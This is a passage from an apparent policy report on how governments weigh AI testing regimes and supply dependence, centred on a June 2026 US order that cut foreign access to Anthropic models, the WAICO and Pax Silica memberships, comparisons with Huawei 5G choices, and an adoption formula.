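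Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer that gives an unreleased model to one trusted institute may refuse to give it to a body that answers to 11 governments, any of which could leak it. Governments also worry about leaks of their own secrets. Alongside its October amendment, Britain proposed limiting international information-sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Britain applied the same limit to AI test results, it would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, four of its nine partners in the network of institutes.

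Members would also have to trust the shared verdict when it was inconvenient. Cambodia and the Philippines, both in ASEAN, have very different relations with China, and each might suspect the other of trying to influence a report on a Chinese model. The group could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing its methods and raw scores and leaving each government to decide how much risk to accept. That would work for tests of fraud or safeguards in local languages, but not for tests related to biological weapons, because the questions could be dangerous to publish.

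### Capacity, wealth and alliance

It is hard to tell how much testing capacity itself affects a country's choice of regime, because the countries that have it tend to be rich and close to the United States. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies, and Singapore is a wealthy security partner. If these five trust American tests more than other countries do, the cause could be their institutes, their money or their alliances. Alliances may also have created some of the capacity, since the United States chose its partners when it convened the network in 2024.

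Kenya and India break the pattern in the table. Kenya is poor and has little testing capacity, but it has been a major non-NATO ally of the United States since 2024, and it joined the network of institutes. India has a large economy but a small safety budget and no American alliance, and it did not take part in the network's exercises. This suggests that relations with the United States matter more than wealth, but two countries are too few to show this reliably, and India may have had other reasons to stay away.

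Britain and Canada both belong to NATO and the Five Eyes, so comparing them roughly controls for alliances. If developers regularly gave Britain models earlier than Canada, Britain's larger institute would be a likely explanation, though it also started a year sooner and Britain is home to Google DeepMind. Better evidence would come from an institute that grew quickly while its country's alliances stayed the same. Japan's planned expansion of its institute could provide that evidence if developers respond by giving Japanese testers earlier access.

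## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

In June 2026, three months before Britain's dispute with Washington over one testing institute, the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, without warning and without exempting allies. Governments usually choose suppliers slowly and for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell how dependence affects their policies. The cut-off offers a rare chance to see that effect because it hit many countries suddenly, on the same evening.

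### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had been giving more foreigners access. In April about 50 organisations received Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members included power, water and healthcare providers.

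Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, names 14 of the countries. Eleven are treaty allies of the United States, and the other three are India, Switzerland and New Zealand. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join.

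On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing members. Three days later, after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

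| Date in 2026 | Event | Foreign access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview for organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 for the public |
| 12 June | US order | Neither new model |
| 26 June | Over 100 US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 | Still neither Anthropic model |
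| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | Fable 5 from 1 July; Mythos 5 still under discussion |

The US order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). A marketing company's guide (Digital Applied, 2026) identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that certain exports now need a licence. The department can send such a notice without writing a new regulation or consulting anyone, so foreign governments had no opportunity to object beforehand.

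Foreign customers lost less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports, citing Bloomberg, that some Glasswing members could also still use Mythos Preview. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, therefore overstates the cut-off when it says all foreign access to Mythos ended.

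### The terms of restoration

American organisations got access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The clearance also covered their foreign staff, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a French ministry could not.

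The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating wider access to Mythos 5 with the government, but gives no date for the model's return to foreign Glasswing members.

In the same announcement, Anthropic made several promises to the US government. It would give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also supply staff and computing power for government testing, report serious misuse, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Anthropic made no comparable promises to foreign governments, although their citizens had also lost access to the models.

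OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, but said such a process should not become the long-term default (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, whereas The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 of them. The restriction kept the models from most Americans as well as most foreigners. Winter-Levy notes that the government later lifted this restriction too.

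The US government kept informal control over access to American models after the order ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, by mid-July, both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. In September, the White House also asked developers to withhold models from Britain's institute. A government that tracked only formal export controls would have thought the problem was over on 1 July.

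### An experiment with no comparison group

In a natural experiment, researchers compare people or countries affected by an event outside the researchers' control with others that were not affected. The June order is a poor example because it applied to every foreign country at once. It also changed governments' beliefs more than the models they used, because few ministries can have depended on a three-day-old model, but all of them learned that Washington could withdraw one in an evening.

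An alliance with the United States did not protect a country's access. The order is a fairly clean test of this because Japan, a treaty ally, and India, which has no American alliance, lost the same models at the same time. Technical cooperation did not help either. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users were still cut off.

A strong position in the supply chain did not protect countries from the cut-off either. Winter-Levy recommends that middle powers look for chokepoints, products that the United States cannot easily obtain elsewhere, because these would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, yet Dutch and South Korean users lost access with everyone else. The two countries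 might have used this leverage if the cut-off had lasted, so the advice could still be sound, but the order shows that leverage may not prevent an abrupt decision.

The US government may also treat allies differently when it has time to plan than it does in an emergency. Anthropic had selected mostly US allies for its June expansion, and Winter-Levy expects allies to lobby for special access if controls become permanent. The June order was written in haste, so it cannot show whether they would get that access.

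The cut-off also hurt the United States. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report relayed by GovConWire. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, warned that China would become more likely to catch up the longer American companies lacked a system for releasing new models widely (Hiru News, carrying a Reuters report). These problems gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. But American users lost access mainly because Anthropic could not check nationality. If developers build such checks, most Americans could keep access under a future order, and Washington would find the order easier to keep in force.

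### What governments did afterwards

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expected many allies to welcome the return of access but called the American approach volatile. That volatility is a reason to depend less on American models, so the question is whether governments did anything after the cut-off that they had not already planned.

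| Government | Commitment before the cut-off | Later step | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit (2025) | Amendment to let ministers require tests of foreign models | Proposed law |
| European Union | €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories" (2025) | Seven gigafactories for about €30 billion | Planned spending |
| Canada | C$2 billion for domestic computing power (2024) | Prime minister's warning about reliance on US technology | Statement |
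| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 (2024) | None known | None known |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees for the IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Stayed out of WAICO | Decision not to join |
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt data-centre campus with US companies (2025) | None known | None known |

**Canada** invoked the cut-off most explicitly, but only in statements. Its government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). The State of AI reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney then told the G7, a group of rich democracies, that the cut-off was a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call", though Cohere sells an alternative to American models and so had a commercial reason to agree with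 Carney. Canada's spending on domestic computing power dates from 2024, well before the cut-off.

Britain went further by proposing a law. The September dispute is a more likely cause than the June order, because the amendment came four months after the order and only a week after Britain's institute regained access to new models. Such a law also could not make Washington permit exports.

**The European Union** offers the strongest evidence of a change in spending. European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty" after the order, and in November Xinhua reported plans for seven gigafactories, which are large computing centres for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion. The 2025 plan was for up to five, supported by €20 billion, so the cost per site barely changed, from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion. But the EU had a reason to expand the programme before anyone lost access to Fable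 5, because a call for interest in 2025 had attracted 76 proposals.

**India** did not join WAICO, which China launched within weeks of the cut-off, although joining was an obvious way to hedge. Losing two American models for 18 days evidently did not outweigh its distrust of Beijing. India had also started work on domestic models before June, so continued spending on them would be weak evidence that the order had an effect.

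Japan and the United Arab Emirates had both committed large sums before June. Neither is known to have announced a new programme because of the cut-off. Changing course would be especially expensive for the Emirates, because their planned data centres need American chips.

Governments changed their statements faster than their budgets or suppliers. In late October, Winter-Levy still judged that many governments had "yet to make serious moves of any kind". This may be ordinary delay, since a budget can take a year to prepare. The cut-off may also have protected existing programmes from budget cuts, an effect that new announcements would not show.

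Governments did not retreat from American supply-chain arrangements either. The United States announced an expansion of Pax Silica on 25 June (Combs (2026), *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*), when foreigners still had access to neither Anthropic model. The European Commission reportedly joined that month. Access was restored five days after the announcement, so its restoration cannot have been a reason for the expansion. But governments normally negotiate such agreements well in advance, so joining in June is weak evidence that the order pushed anyone closer to Washington. It suggests only that the order did not alarm them enough to stop them from joining. Membership had not protected Japan or Britain from the cut-off, though both had belonged from the start.

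### Chips and cloud services

A country can lose access to a hosted model in an evening, but a ban on chip exports works more slowly because chips already in place keep running. If a country's AI chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, it would lose a fifth of its stock in the first year of a complete ban. It would also fall further behind countries still buying newer chips.

Cloud services are a closer comparison to hosted models. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, based on its reading of new EU sanctions against Nayara. India had imposed no such sanctions, but the suspension still disrupted the refinery. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

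The International Criminal Court is a rarer case of an organisation changing supplier. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. It had a stronger reason to act than most governments did in June 2026, because the sanctions targeted it directly. Office software is also much easier to replace than a frontier model.

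American rules on chip exports separate close allies from other customers. Exporting the most advanced chips to most Gulf states has required a licence since October 2023, while Japan and Germany can generally buy them without one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had almost unrestricted access, while most other countries, including India, Singapore and the Emirates, would have faced limits. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

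The Emirates instead negotiated their own agreement, announced that month, to host a data-centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts, with American companies running much of the computing. In return, they promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to bring their security rules closer to American ones to stop chips from reaching China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

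The United States kept most of its leverage by approving chips in instalments. Even at 4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use 140 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the planned campus. The Emirates would need many more licences to fill the campus, and Washington could add conditions each time. The published conditions mainly concern who can use the chips and where they end up. They include little about testing the models that run on them, so a Gulf state can accept an American access regime without adopting rules on frontier safety.

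A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this control to remote computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers who could not import certain Nvidia chips had been renting them abroad. A data centre in Malaysia that serves such a customer may now need American permission, whatever AI agreements Malaysia has signed. Malaysia's government must then consider lost Chinese business as well as access to American hardware.

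### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a cut-off, wherever the model was made. OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, and France's Mistral has released some too, so a government that distrusts Beijing has other choices. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and many users prefer them because they are cheaper.

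The value of this fallback depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives. The gap can be small for ordinary work. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched Fable 5 on the security task that had alarmed the US government, though Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. Anthropic still regarded Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A ministry could probably draft documents with a Chinese model during a cut-off, but a grid operator using one might miss a weakness that Mythos 5 would have found.

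That weakness may not last. In early June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. But American developers would have released stronger models by then, so a country relying only on open-weight models would still be behind.

Chinese models led on OpenRouter in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was unavailable. This is weak evidence that the order made users switch, because other American models remained on sale and Indian start-ups were already switching to save money. To measure the order's effect, researchers would need to compare that week with the weeks before 12 June and after 1 July, and separate foreign customers from American ones.

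Open weights also leave a country dependent on hardware. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which occupy about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model and serve some users, but a national administration would need many such servers. Huawei sells Chinese chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the most advanced ones could breach American export controls. A country that runs Chinese models may therefore still need Washington's consent to add computing capacity.

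American controls could also slow the release of new Chinese models. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. Countries could keep using the weights they already had, but would wait longer for improvements.

A government can use American models every day and keep a tested open-weight model as a standby. Suppose a ministry gains $10,000 a day from using the best American model instead of an open-weight one, after counting the difference in price. Switching permanently would cost it $3.65 million a year. Keeping the American model and losing it for 18 days would cost $180,000, or $680,000 if maintaining the standby cost another $500,000. The ministry would therefore do better to keep the American model and pay for the standby. An Indian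 start-up that finds a Chinese model just as useful and much cheaper, however, gains by switching even if Washington never cuts off access.

The case for American models is weaker if cut-offs are likely to last longer or to come during a political dispute or a cyberattack. The ministry could then lose access when the better model was worth far more than $10,000 a day. A standby model would help only if officials had already installed it, checked its safeguards and moved some real work onto it, which takes much longer than one evening.

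## Which countries have joined which AI arrangements

Few governments changed suppliers after the June cut-off, but many signed AI agreements or declarations in the months around it. Signatures are weak commitments, but membership lists cover many more countries than the evidence on testing or model purchases does. They also make it possible to compare the countries that accepted Huawei in 2021 with those that joined China's organisation in 2026.

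### The lists

*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names 28 of the 29 countries that founded WAICO. It omits Pakistan, whose foreign minister signed the agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. With Pakistan included, the list has 10 African and 12 Asian countries, the same totals as in ThePrint's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

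| Arrangement | Date | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, founders | 16 July 2026 | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia |
| WAICO, later | 30–31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
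| Pax Silica, founders | 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Pax Silica, later | January–May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| Pax Silica, later | June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |
| Pax Silica, later | 31 July 2026 | Italy |
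| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States and one other |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including Canada and France |
| Network of AI security institutes | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

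WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026). The newest may be Singapore, whose digital ministry told parliament on 9 September that the country had received an invitation and would consider it alongside its other dealings with China (MDDI, 2026). The counts below use the 37 members in the table.

The Pax Silica rows add up to 25 signatories: 24 countries and the European Union, for which the Commission signed (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, gave the same total for August. Some lists add Paraguay and Portugal, but neither is among the ten new signatories in June named in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026).

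In the San Francisco Declaration, another Pax Silica text, partners agree to protect critical AI technologies together. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten signatories, and Open Magazine names nine of them. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later.

Another text from the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has more to do with regulation. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 35 countries and regions signed it. The signatories say they want an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. At least 11 of the 35, including Bahrain, had not signed the Pax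 Silica Declaration. The statement's preference for fewer rules is the closest that Washington's partners have come to a common position on AI regulation.

### Countries in two camps, and in none

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, signing the two agreements about three weeks apart. It had already divided its nuclear projects between Russia and China. Joining both looks like a clear case of hedging, but there is no public sign yet that either side has improved its offer in response. Staying in both may also become harder, since Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to tell partners they must pick sides in the AI race with China.

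Excluding China and the United States, WAICO has 36 members and Pax Silica has 23. If countries had joined at random from the other 191 UN members, about four would be in both groups (36 × 23 / 191 ≈ 4.3). Only one is, which suggests some separation between the groups, though much less than it would if every country had been free to join either.

The network of AI security institutes overlaps much more with the American group, as seven of its ten members are in Pax Silica. The others are Canada and France, which both signed the Paris Call, and Kenya, which joined WAICO. Kenya can therefore help write tests with the British institute and also take up Chinese training places. Neither body's known terms forbid doing both.

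About 110 of the 193 UN members have joined none of these three bodies, even if the EU's signature on Pax Silica counts for all 27 of its member states. The countries outside all three include Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Thailand and Turkey.

Not all of these absences are refusals. Bangladesh, for example, received an American invitation to join Pax Silica only in August 2026. Canada joined the launch discussions but is not a signatory. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes criticism of the initiative for leaving out Canada and Mexico, though he still thinks well of its prospects. WAICO is more open to new members, so absence from it is slightly better evidence of reluctance.

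### Comparison with the Huawei positions

Christie and colleagues rated many of these countries on a four-step scale according to their position on Huawei in 2021. In the table, "restrictive" means step 3 or 4, which includes countries whose operators avoided Huawei without a government order. The United States is not on the scale.

| Group | Restrictive in 2021 | Open to Huawei in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
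| WAICO | 1: Vietnam | 7: Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia |
| Pax Silica | 12: Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | 6: Argentina, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Qatar, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| San Francisco Declaration | 5: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, United Kingdom | 3: Qatar, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
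| Network of AI security institutes | 5: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | 1: South Korea |

Of the 70 countries in the study, 29 (41 per cent) were restrictive. The share was 67 per cent among the Pax Silica members in the table and about 12 per cent among the WAICO members.

The table omits some members whose step is less certain, including Chile, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa, but including them could not reverse the pattern. Even if Chile and Singapore had both been open to Huawei, 12 of 20 Pax Silica members would still have been restrictive. At most three of the omitted WAICO members can have been restrictive. None of them was in NATO or a major non-NATO ally in 2021, and only seven countries in the study were restrictive without either tie, four of which were Finland, India, Sweden and Vietnam.

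The same conditions, such as NATO membership, may explain both a government's decision on Huawei and its decision on AI, so the first did not necessarily influence the second. Eight of the 12 restrictive Pax Silica members now belong to NATO.

Opposition to Huawei was also not enough to make a country join Pax Silica. Thirteen restrictive countries have joined neither group in their own name. Eleven are EU members, including Poland and Romania, which had banned Huawei outright. These eleven may have thought the Commission's signature was sufficient, or may have had less to offer a semiconductor partnership than the Netherlands. The other two are Canada and New Zealand, both close intelligence partners of the United States.

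### The exceptions

Six Pax Silica members had been open to Huawei, and changes of government probably explain why two of them joined. The Philippines elected Ferdinand Marcos Jr. in 2022 and Argentina elected Javier Milei in 2023, and both presidents moved closer to Washington than their predecessors. South Korea let its operators choose their 5G suppliers, but it was unsurprisingly a founding member, since it is a US treaty ally and makes much of the memory that AI chips need.

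The United Arab Emirates and Qatar used Huawei equipment without apparent restrictions in 2021, yet both joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The United States had no alternative network supplier to offer them, but it controls the chips their data centres need.

To reassure the Americans about those chips, the Emirati company G42 proposed a system at the June summit that would continuously show where American chips were and who was using them, instead of relying on periodic audits (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). G42 presented the system as a model for other partner countries. The UAE Embassy lists G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment company MGX as part of the official delegation, which suggests that the diplomacy and the business are closely connected.

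The Gulf states have made different choices. Oman joined WAICO, Bahrain signed only the June statement on regulation, and Saudi Arabia has joined neither group, although it also buys American chips. Wanting chips may make a government receptive to Washington without leading it to sign an agreement.

India's government is closer to Washington on AI than the habits of Indian start-ups would suggest. India did not join Pax Silica when it began, and opposition politicians criticised the government for that. It signed ten weeks later, as disputes with the United States over tariffs and energy eased, according to *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026). The timing suggests that India joined as part of a wider repair of relations, and its views on AI safety had not obviously changed in those ten weeks.

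Indonesia was on step 1 for Huawei and joined WAICO at its founding, but its government denies that it has taken sides. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, according to Starr. Another Indonesian official presented membership as a way to get fairer technology transfer. This reasoning is closer to Schweller's account of states that align for gain than to Walt's of states that fear a threat.

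Formal status as a US ally can mean little. The United States made Brazil a major non-NATO ally in 2019, when Jair Bolsonaro was president, but Brazil has since joined WAICO. President Lula, who took office in 2023, has put more effort into BRICS. Seven of the ten countries that were full members of BRICS in 2025 have joined WAICO: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. India and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, and Egypt joined neither.

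Vietnam is the opposite exception, because its operators avoided Huawei in 2021 but it later joined WAICO. Chinese companies were already winning Vietnamese 5G contracts by 2025, so the change did not begin with AI. Vietnam may also have wanted to join quietly, since the chargé d'affaires at its Beijing embassy signed the agreement, whereas Brunei and Togo sent ministers. However, embassies often sign such documents for convenience.

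### Alliance, income and trade

Most Pax Silica members are rich American allies, while most WAICO members are neither rich nor American allies. The shares below leave out the United States, China and the EU as an institution. Allies are NATO members and major non-NATO allies, and income levels follow the World Bank's 2025 classification.

| Characteristic | Pax Silica, 23 countries | WAICO, 36 countries |
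|---|---|---|
| US ally | 15 (65%) | 3 (8%) |
| High income | 18 (78%) | 3 (8%) |

WAICO's three allied members are Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan, and its three high-income members are Brunei, Oman and Russia. The two groups do not overlap, so alliance can be separated from income a little.

| Kind of country | In Pax Silica | In WAICO | Pax Silica share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income ally | 13 | 0 | 100% |
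| High-income, not an ally | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Poorer ally | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Poorer, not an ally | 3 | 30 | 9% |

Income seems to matter more than alliance. High income raises the Pax Silica share by 54 to 60 percentage points among countries with the same alliance status, while being an ally raises it by 31 to 37 points among countries at the same income level. Kazakhstan appears in both columns, and Venezuela, which the World Bank does not classify, counts as poorer.

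But that ranking depends on the definition of an ally. Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, the United States and many Latin American countries promise to help defend one another. Counting the treaty's members as allies would move Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama into the allied rows. If Venezuela, whose membership is disputed, stays where it is, the ranking reverses, with alliance raising the Pax Silica share by 44 to 60 points and income raising it by 34 to 50.

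A more serious problem is that the organisers sought different kinds of members. Washington wanted partners with chip factories, capital or minerals, and rich countries are more likely to have the first two. China presented WAICO as a service to developing countries. The link between income and membership may therefore reflect whom each organiser wanted more than what the governments preferred.

In 2024 all ten countries then in ASEAN traded more goods with China than with the United States, but they have not all joined the same AI arrangement. Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have joined WAICO. The Philippines and Singapore joined Pax Silica, and Thailand joined neither. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) confirmed that ASEAN has no common position on either body, so each government decided for itself.

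Seven of the ten countries chose as Hirschman's argument would predict, but trade cannot explain why the other three chose differently. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and a maritime dispute with China. Singapore has no such treaty but regularly hosts American forces. Thailand is a treaty ally without a comparable dispute, and it stayed out of both groups, which fits Walt's emphasis on threats better than it fits patron-client theory. Three countries are very little evidence for choosing between theories.

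Other governments also joined Pax Silica despite trading heavily with China. Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, four of the six countries that founded it with the United States, trade more with China than with America. They were probably more willing to join because Pax Silica does not require members to stop that trade.

### Commitments beyond a signature

Few members of WAICO or Pax Silica have done more than sign. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026, almost four months after the founding ceremony, China became the first of WAICO's 38 founding members to approve the agreement through its legislature. That pace is not slow for a treaty. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, so it does not need ratification.

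Several members have AI laws, but these did not result from joining the groups. Kazakhstan and Vietnam adopted theirs in late 2025, before WAICO existed, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act a year before Pax Silica began. Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden remain subject to the EU's AI Act regardless of what they agree to in Pax Silica. At least seven of Pax Silica's 23 partner countries therefore have binding rules for developers of the largest models, even though the group's June summit statement favours lighter regulation.

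Joining the network of institutes is more demanding, because each member contributes a testing body. Five of Pax Silica's partner countries belong to the network, compared with only Kenya from WAICO. The network is older than both groups, so neither can have caused this difference.

Pax Silica has so far had its most tangible effect on a member in the Philippines, where the American and Philippine governments announced plans in April 2026 for a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. The zone is unrelated to model testing. In May, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The Philippine government insisted that its own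 law would apply, and it remained a member of Pax Silica.

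## A model of regime adoption, with worked examples

Membership lists show what governments have signed, but not how a government weighs a military ally against a trading partner. A simple formula can at least make assumptions about that weighing explicit. Most governments have only begun to choose among AI regimes, so the formula has to rely on evidence from 5G and nuclear power. How far that evidence applies depends on how closely frontier models resemble those technologies.

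### How far the analogy goes

| | 5G networks | Nuclear reactors | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Billions of euros for a large operator | New fuel takes years to arrange; replacing the plant is rarely practical | Low for office work; higher once a model runs inside other software |
| Two suppliers at once | Possible, at extra cost | Possible, usually at separate sites | Easy, even within one office |
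| Speed of change | Several years | A decade or more | Weeks for simple uses |
| Who can cut supply | The manufacturer, or Washington through chip controls | The supplier state, through fuel and parts | For hosted models, the developer or its government; for downloaded ones, nobody |
| Free substitute | None | None | Open-weight models, though the hardware costs money |

Governments choose rules and suppliers separately, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Kazakhstan accepted American conditions on nuclear cooperation and later ordered Russian reactors. Combining one country's rules with another's suppliers is easier with AI because it adds little cost.

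American control over components should carry over as well. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 corporate and institutional investors, is developing AI models for robots and factories. According to Brookings, Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export law. Hosted models add another risk. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes researchers who say that servers inside British data centres "could become unusable" if developers or their governments restricted access.

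Alliances probably matter for AI too, but mainly for decisions that governments make themselves, such as which texts to sign and which models ministries may use. Companies made some of the 5G decisions in the Huawei data, and they make a much larger share of the decisions about AI models.

For now, lock-in is weaker for AI than for 5G or nuclear power. Brookings expects switching to become more expensive as foreign systems move from offices into factories and infrastructure, where data builds up in proprietary formats and workers learn one supplier's tools. A February 2026 Chatham House paper on national AI strategies warns that this can happen unnoticed. By 2031, switching AI suppliers may therefore be more like Germany's slow removal of Huawei than it is in 2026.

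The nuclear record understates the risk that a supplier's government will cut off access to an AI model. Russia has been far more restrained about cutting off nuclear fuel than the United States was with Fable 5, partly because Rosatom has to persuade buyers that it will be reliable for 60 years. Customers who lose a hosted model can return the day access resumes, so the supplier's government risks less by interrupting access.

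### The formula

For each decision about rules, tests or access, the formula adds up the pressures on a government:

leaning = (a × security reliance) + (b × economic dependence) + (c × testing capacity) + (d × fit with standards) − (e × switching cost)

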